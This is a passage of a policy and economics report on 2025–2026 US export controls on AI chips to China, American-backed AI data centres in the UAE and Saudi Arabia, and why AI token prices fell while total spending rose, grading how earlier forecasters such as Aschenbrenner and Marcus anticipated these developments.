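Washington licensed H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, reportedly for up to 100,000 chips each. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

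By then, Beijing was running its own licensing system. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August and said that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 chips over the following months. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story that relied on unnamed sources.

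That stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be only $4,000 a chip. The Reuters prices imply that an H200 in a complete server cost nearly $40,000 in China a year earlier. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy between 60,000 and 100,000 chips, which is much closer to the reported deliveries. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

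On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Beijing's caution reflects concern about dependence on American technology. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. The companies clearly wanted more. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a server with banned Blackwell chips.

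The H200 totals also leave out chips weak enough to sell without special permission. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. These are orders and not deliveries, but they are worth more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter.

### Lobbying, bargaining or presidential whim?

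Nvidia's lobbying is the best-documented cause of the loosening. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, pressed for H200 sales for months before the January rule. In 2025 the company also lobbied, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill on chip exports, from the defence package. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, put Nvidia's spending at $5 million. The US government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid similar pressure from industry, though foreign governments had also complained.

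Nvidia sometimes loses, as it did over the H20 restriction of April 2025 and the remote-access rule. By December 2026, Banks was complaining that Huang now said he supported the legislation he had fought. According to Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, Huang had resigned in November amid allegations about his personal relationships and returned after Trump vouched for him. His return prompted new demands in both parties for tighter controls.

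Trade bargaining explains the timing of some decisions. Trump allowed H200 sales after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, and Reuters describes the arrangement as negotiated by Washington and Beijing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had linked the return of the H20 to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. But China let in so few H200s that, if the sales were a concession, it did not treat them as a valuable one. Trade talks also did not prevent the November rule, which came less than two months after Trump met Xi again. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes how Senate Democrats, at the time of that meeting, pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi.

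Some officials made a strategic argument for selling the chips, saying that if Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, Chinese chipmakers will have fewer customers and less money to improve. In July 2025 Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Some supporters probably believe this argument, but it cannot explain the reversals. A country that wants foreign customers to depend on its products has to supply them reliably, and each new ban gave Chinese companies another reason to switch. Lutnick's remark also gave Beijing good reason to distrust the offer of American chips.

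The rules changed quickly because the president is free to act, and policy can change whenever someone new persuades him. In May 2025, officials needed only an announcement to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Trump announced the H200 policy on 8 December 2025, and a BIS rule was in force 38 days later.

The rules can also depend on which officials are in charge. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to approve H200 sales faster. But the BIS press release for the restrictive November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their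 rules, so this suggests a disagreement inside the administration.

The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a steadier trend, in which the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022 and the long-term direction is clear. That fits the period as a whole, since the government never approved Blackwell sales and has now restricted remote use too. But "fits and starts" suggests that the expansion only paused in 2025, when the administration in fact loosened the controls by raising the performance score of the chips it was willing to sell to China from 4,800 to 21,000.

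Congress has been more consistent. In January 2026 the House passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, published by the data-centre company Introl. By July, lawmakers had added three export-control measures to the defence bill, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's protest. If the bills pass, a president acting alone could not approve Blackwell sales for at least 18 months, which would make another reversal like 2025's much harder.

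### Should the United States sell the chips?

Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sales to China give Nvidia money for research and may slow the growth of Chinese rivals. The H200 is also a generation behind the chips American companies buy, and the January rule caps how many China can have.

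Opponents reply that China is short of computing power and that the H200 would relieve the shortage. Chinese chips do not yet match the H200, especially for training. Blackwell's superiority matters little if a Chinese company can buy more of the older chips and use more electricity and space to run them. The cap is also looser than it looks, because it depends on how many H200s Americans have bought, not on how much computing power China already has.

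The disagreement depends largely on whether an H200 sold to China replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. If companies such as Huawei could make many more chips but lack buyers, American sales would take business from them. If they already sell everything they can make, the H200s are extra. The tripling of H200 server prices suggests a general shortage, which supports the opponents of sales. Beijing's instruction to use Chinese chips for running models also weakens the argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips, because it guarantees domestic manufacturers a market however many H200s China imports for training.

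Smuggling complicates the arguments for and against sales. In December, Huang acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally. Supporters of sales can argue that a ban sends some of the trade underground, while opponents can argue for tracking the chips. Nvidia has announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips would have to use software that lets the US government check where the chips are.

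### What the forecasters expected

Aschenbrenner's argument implied that export controls would tighten as AI improved, because no government would sell a rival the means to build a decisive weapon. Dubach therefore counts the 2025 loosening against him. But in the security chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner did not predict how the controls would change. He called the government's pursuit of them prescient, guessed that they might triple Chinese labs' computing costs, and argued that stolen algorithms mattered more.

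The loosening therefore rates as "not mentioned", but it still counts as a miss, because his account of how governments would behave depended on officials taking such matters seriously. In 2025, while models were improving quickly, the White House was negotiating a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. He did expect Washington to be slow and clumsy before it acted decisively, and the tightening of late 2026 fits that better. The BIS press release referred to "super intelligence" chips, but this is weak evidence that officials now share his view, because the release uses the phrase for ordinary AI hardware.

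His guess about cost is hard to check. The threefold rise in H200 server prices matches it closely, but that is only one product in one year, and Beijing's import limits caused part of the rise.

*AI 2027* treated the export controls as background. In its scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, from smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The scenario was published before the H20 restriction and the reversals that followed, and it does not include a US president who lets China buy advanced chips in return for a share of the proceeds. This is better described as an omission than an error, because *AI 2027* never said that Washington would keep the controls in place. It was also about right that China would be short of chips, though it did not predict that Beijing would turn away chips Washington had approved.

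In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treated export controls as an example of "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argued that such policies are hard to enforce and can make society less resilient. They advised governments on policy but did not forecast what the US would do, so they too rate as "not mentioned". The omission matters less for them than for the AGI-race forecasters, because their argument did not depend on which country had more chips.

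China's refusal of H200s is harder for the race forecasters to explain. A government that expected AGI within two years would want every H200 it could get. Beijing mostly accepted slower progress to build its own chip industry, as a government might if it expected the contest to last decades. It did let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest.

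## How did Gulf states become hosts for American AI computing?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were bargaining for American chips while China was turning them away. Both Gulf states had land, energy and money for data centres, but neither could buy large numbers of the best chips without the US government's permission. In May 2025 the Trump administration made a deal with the UAE, and that November it approved chip exports to both countries.

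Far less exists than the two countries have announced. The biggest project, a campus in Abu Dhabi, is meant to reach 5 gigawatts. By December 2026 its builders had finished building the first 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent, but were still preparing it for use.

### What each side could offer

An AI data centre needs a huge amount of electricity in one place, and a developer in the United States may wait years for permits and a grid connection. A Gulf government can arrange most of this itself. For the Abu Dhabi campus, the UAE set aside 10 square miles and promised nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Nearly half the world's people live within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for cloud services to respond quickly. The Gulf also has money to invest, with about $900 billion in Saudi Arabia's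 Public Investment Fund alone.

Power is less plentiful than advertised. Zanon (2026) estimates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use electricity equal to up to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

The US government could withhold the chips, and it had limited technology exports to the UAE because of the country's close ties to China, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. The UAE was a close security partner, but its export classification grouped it with countries likely to let sensitive goods pass to others, a "mixed signal" according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026).

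This leverage lasts beyond a single approval because a large campus needs so many chips. Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, estimates that 84 megawatts will run about 27,000 Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that rate, about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, 5 gigawatts would run about 1.6 million chips, and the host would have to replace them as they aged.

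### From Trump's visit to licence-free chips

Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Mohamed's brother and national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun, is building the campus. The two governments reserved its computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and agreed to tighten checks on who uses it.

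A week later G42 launched Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the cost of that gigawatt at $30 billion. At the same rate, the whole campus would cost $150 billion. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

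Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up Humain the same month. The company has since made deals with Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Elon Musk's xAI, among others.

The chips took longer. In November 2025 the administration authorised sales of 70,000 Nvidia GB300s to G42 and Humain, according to Dubach. At Humain's ratio of chips to power, those would use about 220 megawatts across the two countries, so most of the announced capacity still depended on later decisions.

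In July 2026 BIS went much further and moved the UAE into the group of countries it treats most favourably. The UAE is the only member of the group that belongs to none of the multilateral export-control agreements, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) exempts only Emirati government agencies, two Emirati companies and a list of American companies from needing a licence to buy AI chips. Some press reports gave the impression that anyone in the UAE could now buy them freely, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs corrects in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies the two Emirati companies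 as G42 and Core42. They must apply again to keep the exemption if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027.

G42, the UAE's national AI champion, has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). It may therefore become majority American-owned to keep its supply of American chips.

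### How much computing power is there?

Headlines about Gulf computing mix plans, permissions and working machines. The table separates them as of early December 2026.

| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 gigawatts at the Abu Dhabi campus, including 1 for Stargate UAE | Humain: 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034 |
| Licensed | A share of 70,000 GB300s; no licence needed by approved buyers since July 2026 | A share of the same 70,000; later purchases need new licences |
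| Built or delivered | Buildings for 200 megawatts and a first batch of chips | 18,000 GB300s |
| Operating | Nothing confirmed at the campus | The 18,000 GB300s, by Dubach's account, and a system of AMD chips |

On 8 December, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the first two buildings were complete and entering testing before opening. Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* had earlier reported the first chip delivery, but not the number of chips. The project is a little late. A year before, Kamel's (2025) *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* had reported a target of September at the latest. Nagraj's (2026) *UAE–US AI Campus* reports that the same developer is also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

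Saudi Arabia has working AI systems but is further from its targets. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September that the AMD system was serving customers and that the partners planned to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says the plan includes 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. All the kingdom's data centres together had 467 megawatts of capacity in early 2026, so Humain's 2030 target means adding four times that amount for AI alone.

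Most of that is at an early stage. Humain and DataVolt began work on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea in late summer, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that in October Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, at an estimated cost of $1 billion.

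Two loans that Humain signed in November help explain why announced capacity so far exceeds what has been built. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that one loan, of up to $293 million, will pay for chips that use about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to $373 million, will pay for substations and power lines for up to 1 gigawatt. The chips therefore cost about $12 million per megawatt, roughly thirty times the $0.4 million per megawatt for the grid. Because connecting a site to power costs so much less than filling it with chips, a large grid connection is weak evidence that a large data centre will follow.

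### What the war with Iran changed

American and Israeli forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American troops. In March, Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Iran's armed forces then threatened the new campus directly. In April they released a video showing a map of what they said was the Stargate UAE site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted.

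Emirati officials have been reconsidering the design since the attacks began. Four people told Reuters that the 5 gigawatts will now probably be spread over several sites around the country. Officials are also considering missile and drone interceptors, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase is going ahead at its current site, with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would affect cost or timing.

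Spreading the campus across separate sites would make it harder to destroy but less suited to training a frontier model. The chips in a large training run work best close together because they exchange data constantly. Separate sites could still answer customers' questions well.

Investors and governments became more cautious about the data centers but did not abandon their plans. Daniel Benaim, a former US official now at the Middle East Institute, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had sold themselves as safe havens. Humain says it remains on schedule. It is seeking $2.5 billion from outside investors and preparing to list its shares, though probably not mainly because of the war. The Public Investment Fund has told its companies to rely less on the fund, and Humain's chief executive had already announced the listing plan in October 2025.

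Gulf money is also still going into American AI. OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

The war made the Gulf more dangerous for American chips, but it also made them easier to send there by bringing Washington and Abu Dhabi closer together. When BIS relaxed its rules in July, it cited the UAE's "key role" in the American campaign.

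### Would the safeguards work?

Critics worry first that China will gain access to the chips, either through smuggling or through Chinese customers who rent them remotely. The UAE is a major trading hub, and BIS acknowledged in the July rule that smuggling networks might try to exploit its transport links. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country, and the May 2025 agreement restricts who may use the campus. These measures should work fairly well against physical smuggling from a single well-known site, where inspectors can count the racks. Remote use is harder to police because a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary, so preventing it depends on how well cloud companies check their customers.

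Foreign leverage is a harder problem. American ownership of G42 would give Washington more legal control, but the buildings would still stand on Emirati land and depend on Emirati power. A host that seized the cluster would lose its supply of new chips, parts and software, and the cluster would be obsolete within a few years. Seizure would be foolish for a government that expects AI to develop over decades. It could make sense only if a few months with a powerful cluster might be decisive, as race forecasters believe. People often disagree about the Gulf deals because they disagree about how fast AI will advance.

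Supporters also argue that if the United States had refused, the Gulf would have turned to Chinese suppliers. The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China is a real gain in that respect. But the threat was probably weaker than it sounded, because Chinese manufacturers have struggled to meet demand at home and could hardly have supplied enough chips for gigawatts of computing in 2025.

None of these safeguards protects data centres against missiles. American supporters of the deals had focused on China, but Iran has caused the only publicly known damage to American data centres in the Gulf.

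### Who saw it coming?

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that some companies were "rumored to be betting" on building their clusters in the Middle East. He linked to a November 2023 New York Times report about American concerns over G42 and China. Microsoft had invested in G42 in spring 2024. The idea of Gulf computing was already circulating a year before Trump's visit, so the event itself should not have astonished close followers of the industry.

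Aschenbrenner wanted the clusters built in the United States or in close democratic allies. He compared foreign chip factories to foreign uranium deposits, and a foreign AGI data centre to nuclear weapons "built and stored abroad". He warned that someone with physical access to the machines could more easily steal a model's weights and perhaps pass them to China, and that the host might seize the data centre once the race became tense. Even an unspoken threat to do either, he argued, would give a dictator leverage over the United States, much as oil had in the 1970s.

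His argument holds even if the campus never trains a frontier model, because a company serving customers from Abu Dhabi has to load its model's weights onto chips there, where they could be stolen. But all three dangers he described came from the host, and he did not mention in this passage that a neighbour might bomb the data centre. There is no public evidence yet of theft, seizure or blackmail, but the campus has not opened, so we can conclude little from that.

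Under this report's grades, he named the event as a possibility. He gave no size for a Gulf project, so the scale is graded "not mentioned". But he expected a single 100-gigawatt cluster by 2030, so 5 gigawatts would hardly have surprised him.

Aschenbrenner's main miss was Washington's sponsorship of the Gulf projects. He thought companies might put foreign money and easy permits ahead of national security, and he looked to the government to put security first. Instead, the president unveiled the campus, and BIS later exempted its builder from licensing. Dubach credits him with real foresight for raising the Gulf before most of the deals, but also observes that the government he expected to take over the laboratories approved what he had warned against. Aschenbrenner never predicted that officials would block such projects, so this too is "not mentioned", but it counts as a miss for the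 same reason as the loosening of chip controls. In his defence, the demand that G42 become American suggests that officials do care who controls the chips, although they have addressed this through ownership rather than location, which was his concern.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not discuss Gulf hosting in their June 2024 essay or in *AI as Normal Technology*, which came out a month before the deal, so they are rated "not mentioned" throughout. As with the export controls, this omission does little to weaken their argument. The official case for the campus is closer to their view of AI than to Aschenbrenner's, since the two governments presented it mainly as a way to sell cloud services to the region. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. On Narayanan and Kapoor's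 account, changing how those offices work would take longer than connecting them.

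## Why did prices fall while total spending rose?

Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere, while the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling five- to tenfold a year, on the more careful estimates. Spending has risen because customers buy many more tokens than they did, and because AI companies are building for demand they expect later. Customers buy more tokens partly because the newest models use so many on each task. Both camps had noticed falling prices by June 2024, and Aschenbrenner also expected spending to rise sharply.

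People often confuse four quantities:

- **The price of a fixed level of ability** is what a million tokens cost from the cheapest model that can match, say, GPT-4 on a test. It fell very fast.
- **The price of the newest top model** is what a million tokens cost from the best model on sale. It has gone up and down.
- **The cost of a finished task** is the price per token times the number of tokens used. It fell for work that older models could already do, and rose for the hardest work the best models can manage.
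- **Total spending** covers what customers pay for AI and what companies invest in it. Both rose.

### What a million tokens cost

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model writes. A common way to get a single figure is to assume three input tokens for every output token:

price = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a DeepLearning.AI article. With input weighted three times as heavily as output, its combined price was (3 × $30 + $60) / 4, or $37.50 per million tokens. The table shows combined prices for some later OpenAI models, calculated the same way. The 2026 prices come from the blog of Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks them.

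| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4o, after a price cut | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | $4.38 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | $15 | $60 | $26.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $5 | $30 | $11.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Autumn 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $16.00 |

After a price cut, GPT-4o cost 88 per cent less than GPT-4 and was at least as good. A month later, OpenAI was charging six times GPT-4o's price for o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Anyone who compared only the top models would have concluded that AI was getting more expensive, even though the price of existing abilities had fallen sharply.

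Some new models also cost more than their predecessors in 2026. The blogger dsebastien pointed out in *AI API prices are rising* that GPT-5.5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.4, released six weeks earlier, and that Google charged five times as much for input to Gemini 3.5 Flash as it had for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The increase was harder to see with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which had the same standard price per token as the previous Sonnet but split text into more tokens. When Willison tested it on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the English version came to 42 per cent more tokens and the Mandarin version to 1 per cent more.

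Then prices came down again. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model of that generation, by 80 per cent on 30 July. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both launched at prices 20 per cent lower than their predecessors'. Google instead set the prices of its two best Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December, when an introductory offer ended.

The price businesses pay also depends on which models they choose. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) uses data from the company's spending platform for American businesses. The average price they paid for a million tokens fell 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Part of that drop came from price cuts and part from customers switching to cheaper models, so it doesn't measure the change in any one model's price. The top models' share of tokens fell from 53 per cent to 45 per cent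 in about a month.

### How fast did the price of a fixed ability fall?

The most quoted figures come from Epoch AI, which took the scores of well-known models on six tests and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match each score. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell 40-fold a year. The cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5's score on a general-knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, a nearly 290-fold drop.

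Stanford's AI Index also published the range of 9 to 900, according to Silicon Canals, but this is not a second measurement. The underlying prices run from November 2021 to February 2025, and the fastest falls came in the last year. Epoch AI has since warned that these figures leave out the extra tokens reasoning models use, and that developers may have tuned cheap models to the tests.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the first problem by pricing the whole test. For each model they multiplied the tokens it used by the price per token, which gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA alone. They then fitted this equation:

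log(price of the test) = a + b × (score) + c × (time)

The score is put on a scale that accounts for each test's maximum, and c gives the yearly fall in price at a constant score. The analysis excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a sensible customer would not buy it. Between April 2024 and November 2025, prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for a test of fixing software bugs was 4.7-fold a year, but it was based on only 13 prices, and its margin of error included no fall at all.

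Prices also fell faster at higher levels of performance. The price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. New abilities start out expensive, so their prices can fall further than those of the cheapest models, which already cost very little.

In February 2026 Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to get about 27 per cent of them right. That December GPT-5.2 matched that score with 5 million. Each of the newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

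Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found much slower price declines by tracking classes of model instead of levels of ability. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy class and every 1.55 years in the middle class, which are declines of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. These results are compatible with the faster ones because an economy model from 2026 can do far more than one from 2024.

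### Why tokens got cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much each cause contributed. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so none of them can add much profit, and its price should follow its technical cost. On GPQA, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year. Chips that did the same work for about 30 per cent less each year account for a factor of 1.43, which leaves 3.2 for better models and software. Prices of all models together fell slightly faster than those of open ones, by a further factor of 1.15, and they attributed that to competition squeezing profits:

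1.43 × 3.2 × 1.15 ≈ 5.3

In competition mathematics, the last factor was 2.5, so competition between developers may matter a lot in some markets. The method assumes that open and closed models improved equally fast. If closed developers had better techniques, some of the price decline attributed to competition came from engineering.

The "better models and software" include smaller models, which need less calculation for every token. The investment firm a16z lists longer training as a major reason that small models got so good, and distillation helped too. Sparse designs such as DeepSeek's also reduce calculation, because they use only part of the model for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open models, sparse ones were the best value at medium and high scores, while ordinary ones were still the best value at the lowest.

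Batching, or serving many customers at once, matters at least as much to the cost of running a service. To write one token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters might occupy 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 reads about 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most 69 tokens a second for a single customer, or about 247,000 an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $8. But each time the chip reads the parameters, it can use them to write a token for every customer in the batch. With 50 customers, the cost drops to about 16 cents. The real saving is somewhat smaller, because the chip must also read each customer's earlier text. A busy service is still far cheaper per token than a quiet one, so growing demand brings costs down.

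Developers also avoid repeated work by storing text that a model has already processed. OpenAI charges $8 per million new input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra but 40 cents per million stored ones. It also used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite some of the software that runs its models, which cut the cost of serving them by 20 per cent, according to the announcement Willison quotes.

A 20 per cent saving can't explain an 80 per cent price cut. OpenAI may have had other savings, but it also faced competition. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing cheaper models to keep customers who were moving to Chinese ones. Few American businesses had moved, and Ramp puts the share using open models at 3.6 per cent at most. But the threat of customers leaving may have been enough to push prices down.

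Some of the lowest prices may not last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that these prices are below the cost of serving the models and that lenders are covering the difference. If so, part of the fall in prices comes from a subsidy that will end when the lenders want to be repaid.

### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

Gundlach and colleagues' other main result is that while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. In their example, the price of a token falls tenfold, but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, so the answer costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA, about half the apparent progress disappeared once they held the cost constant.

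Reasoning models are the clearest case, since OpenAI bills their reasoning as output. If a customer sent 1,500 tokens and GPT-4o answered in 500, the request cost just under 1 cent at the prices in the table. If o1-preview used 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer, the same request cost 32 cents, 37 times as much, although its price per token was only six times as high.

By late 2026, list prices had become a poor guide to what a job would cost. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes what it spends to run its tests on each model, and Willison reproduced the October figures. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same prices per token, but the tests cost $13,129 on Fable and $5,324 on Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 cost less than half as much per token as Astra, yet running the tests on it cost $8,708.

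Agents use even more tokens because they reread the same files and results at every step. On Willison's first day with Claude Fable 5, the model wrote about 300,000 tokens and reread 57.6 million stored ones. That is nearly 200 tokens read for each one written, so the usual assumption of three to one is of little use to people who run agents. Willison's bill was about $83, and would have been about $517 higher without the discount for stored text.

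Costs like these surprised large companies. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that other companies made a cheaper model the default. In the spring, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had been saying that an engineer earning $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens.

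Any particular task still gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI imagines a complicated piece of software that costs $50,000 to build when AI first becomes able to do it. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later. Bills keep rising because by then customers want AI to do harder tasks.

### Where the money went

When prices fall 41 per cent, a seller has to sell 69 per cent more tokens to keep its revenue level. Ramp found that volume was growing but warned that it might not be growing fast enough. The 1 per cent of firms that spend most on AI supply most of the developers' business revenue, and their monthly spending per employee fell 9.7 per cent in August, to $7,205. That is weak evidence of a lasting decline, because many engineers are on holiday in August and Ramp had already revised July's figure upwards.

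Over a longer period revenue clearly rose, as higher volume more than made up for lower prices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) in early 2026 at $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. Later in the year, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's above $65 billion.

Developers' costs rose too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Stanford HAI put OpenAI's computing bill for 2025 at $16.3 billion, divided about equally between serving customers and research. Cheaper tokens can therefore explain only part of the rise in spending, because developers would still have paid to train new models even if customers had not used more AI.

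Investment in data centres is larger still. In June the newsletter Tech Economics (2026) reported that the four largest US technology companies planned over $650 billion of capital spending for 2026. By October, Fortune was reporting plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, though not all of this spending is for AI.

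Much of this is a bet on future customers. Some smaller companies have borrowed to build data centres before finding tenants, and Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds would be vulnerable if token prices don't hold up, Roytburg reports. The building also helps push prices down. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and owners of idle chips have good reason to cut their prices.

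### Marcus's price wars and meagre profits

On 10 March 2024, Gary Marcus posted seven predictions for that year. He expected seven to ten GPT-4-level models, no massive advance, price wars, very little "moat" for anyone, no robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), modest lasting adoption by companies, and modest profits split seven to ten ways.

Marcus gave his own predictions seven out of seven, then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people debate AI, for a critique. Habryka gave them 3.25. Both counted the prediction of price wars as right, though Habryka had expected even fiercer competition and noted that the best models still sold at a large premium. They disagreed mainly about whether reasoning models were a massive advance, whether adoption was modest, and who had made money.

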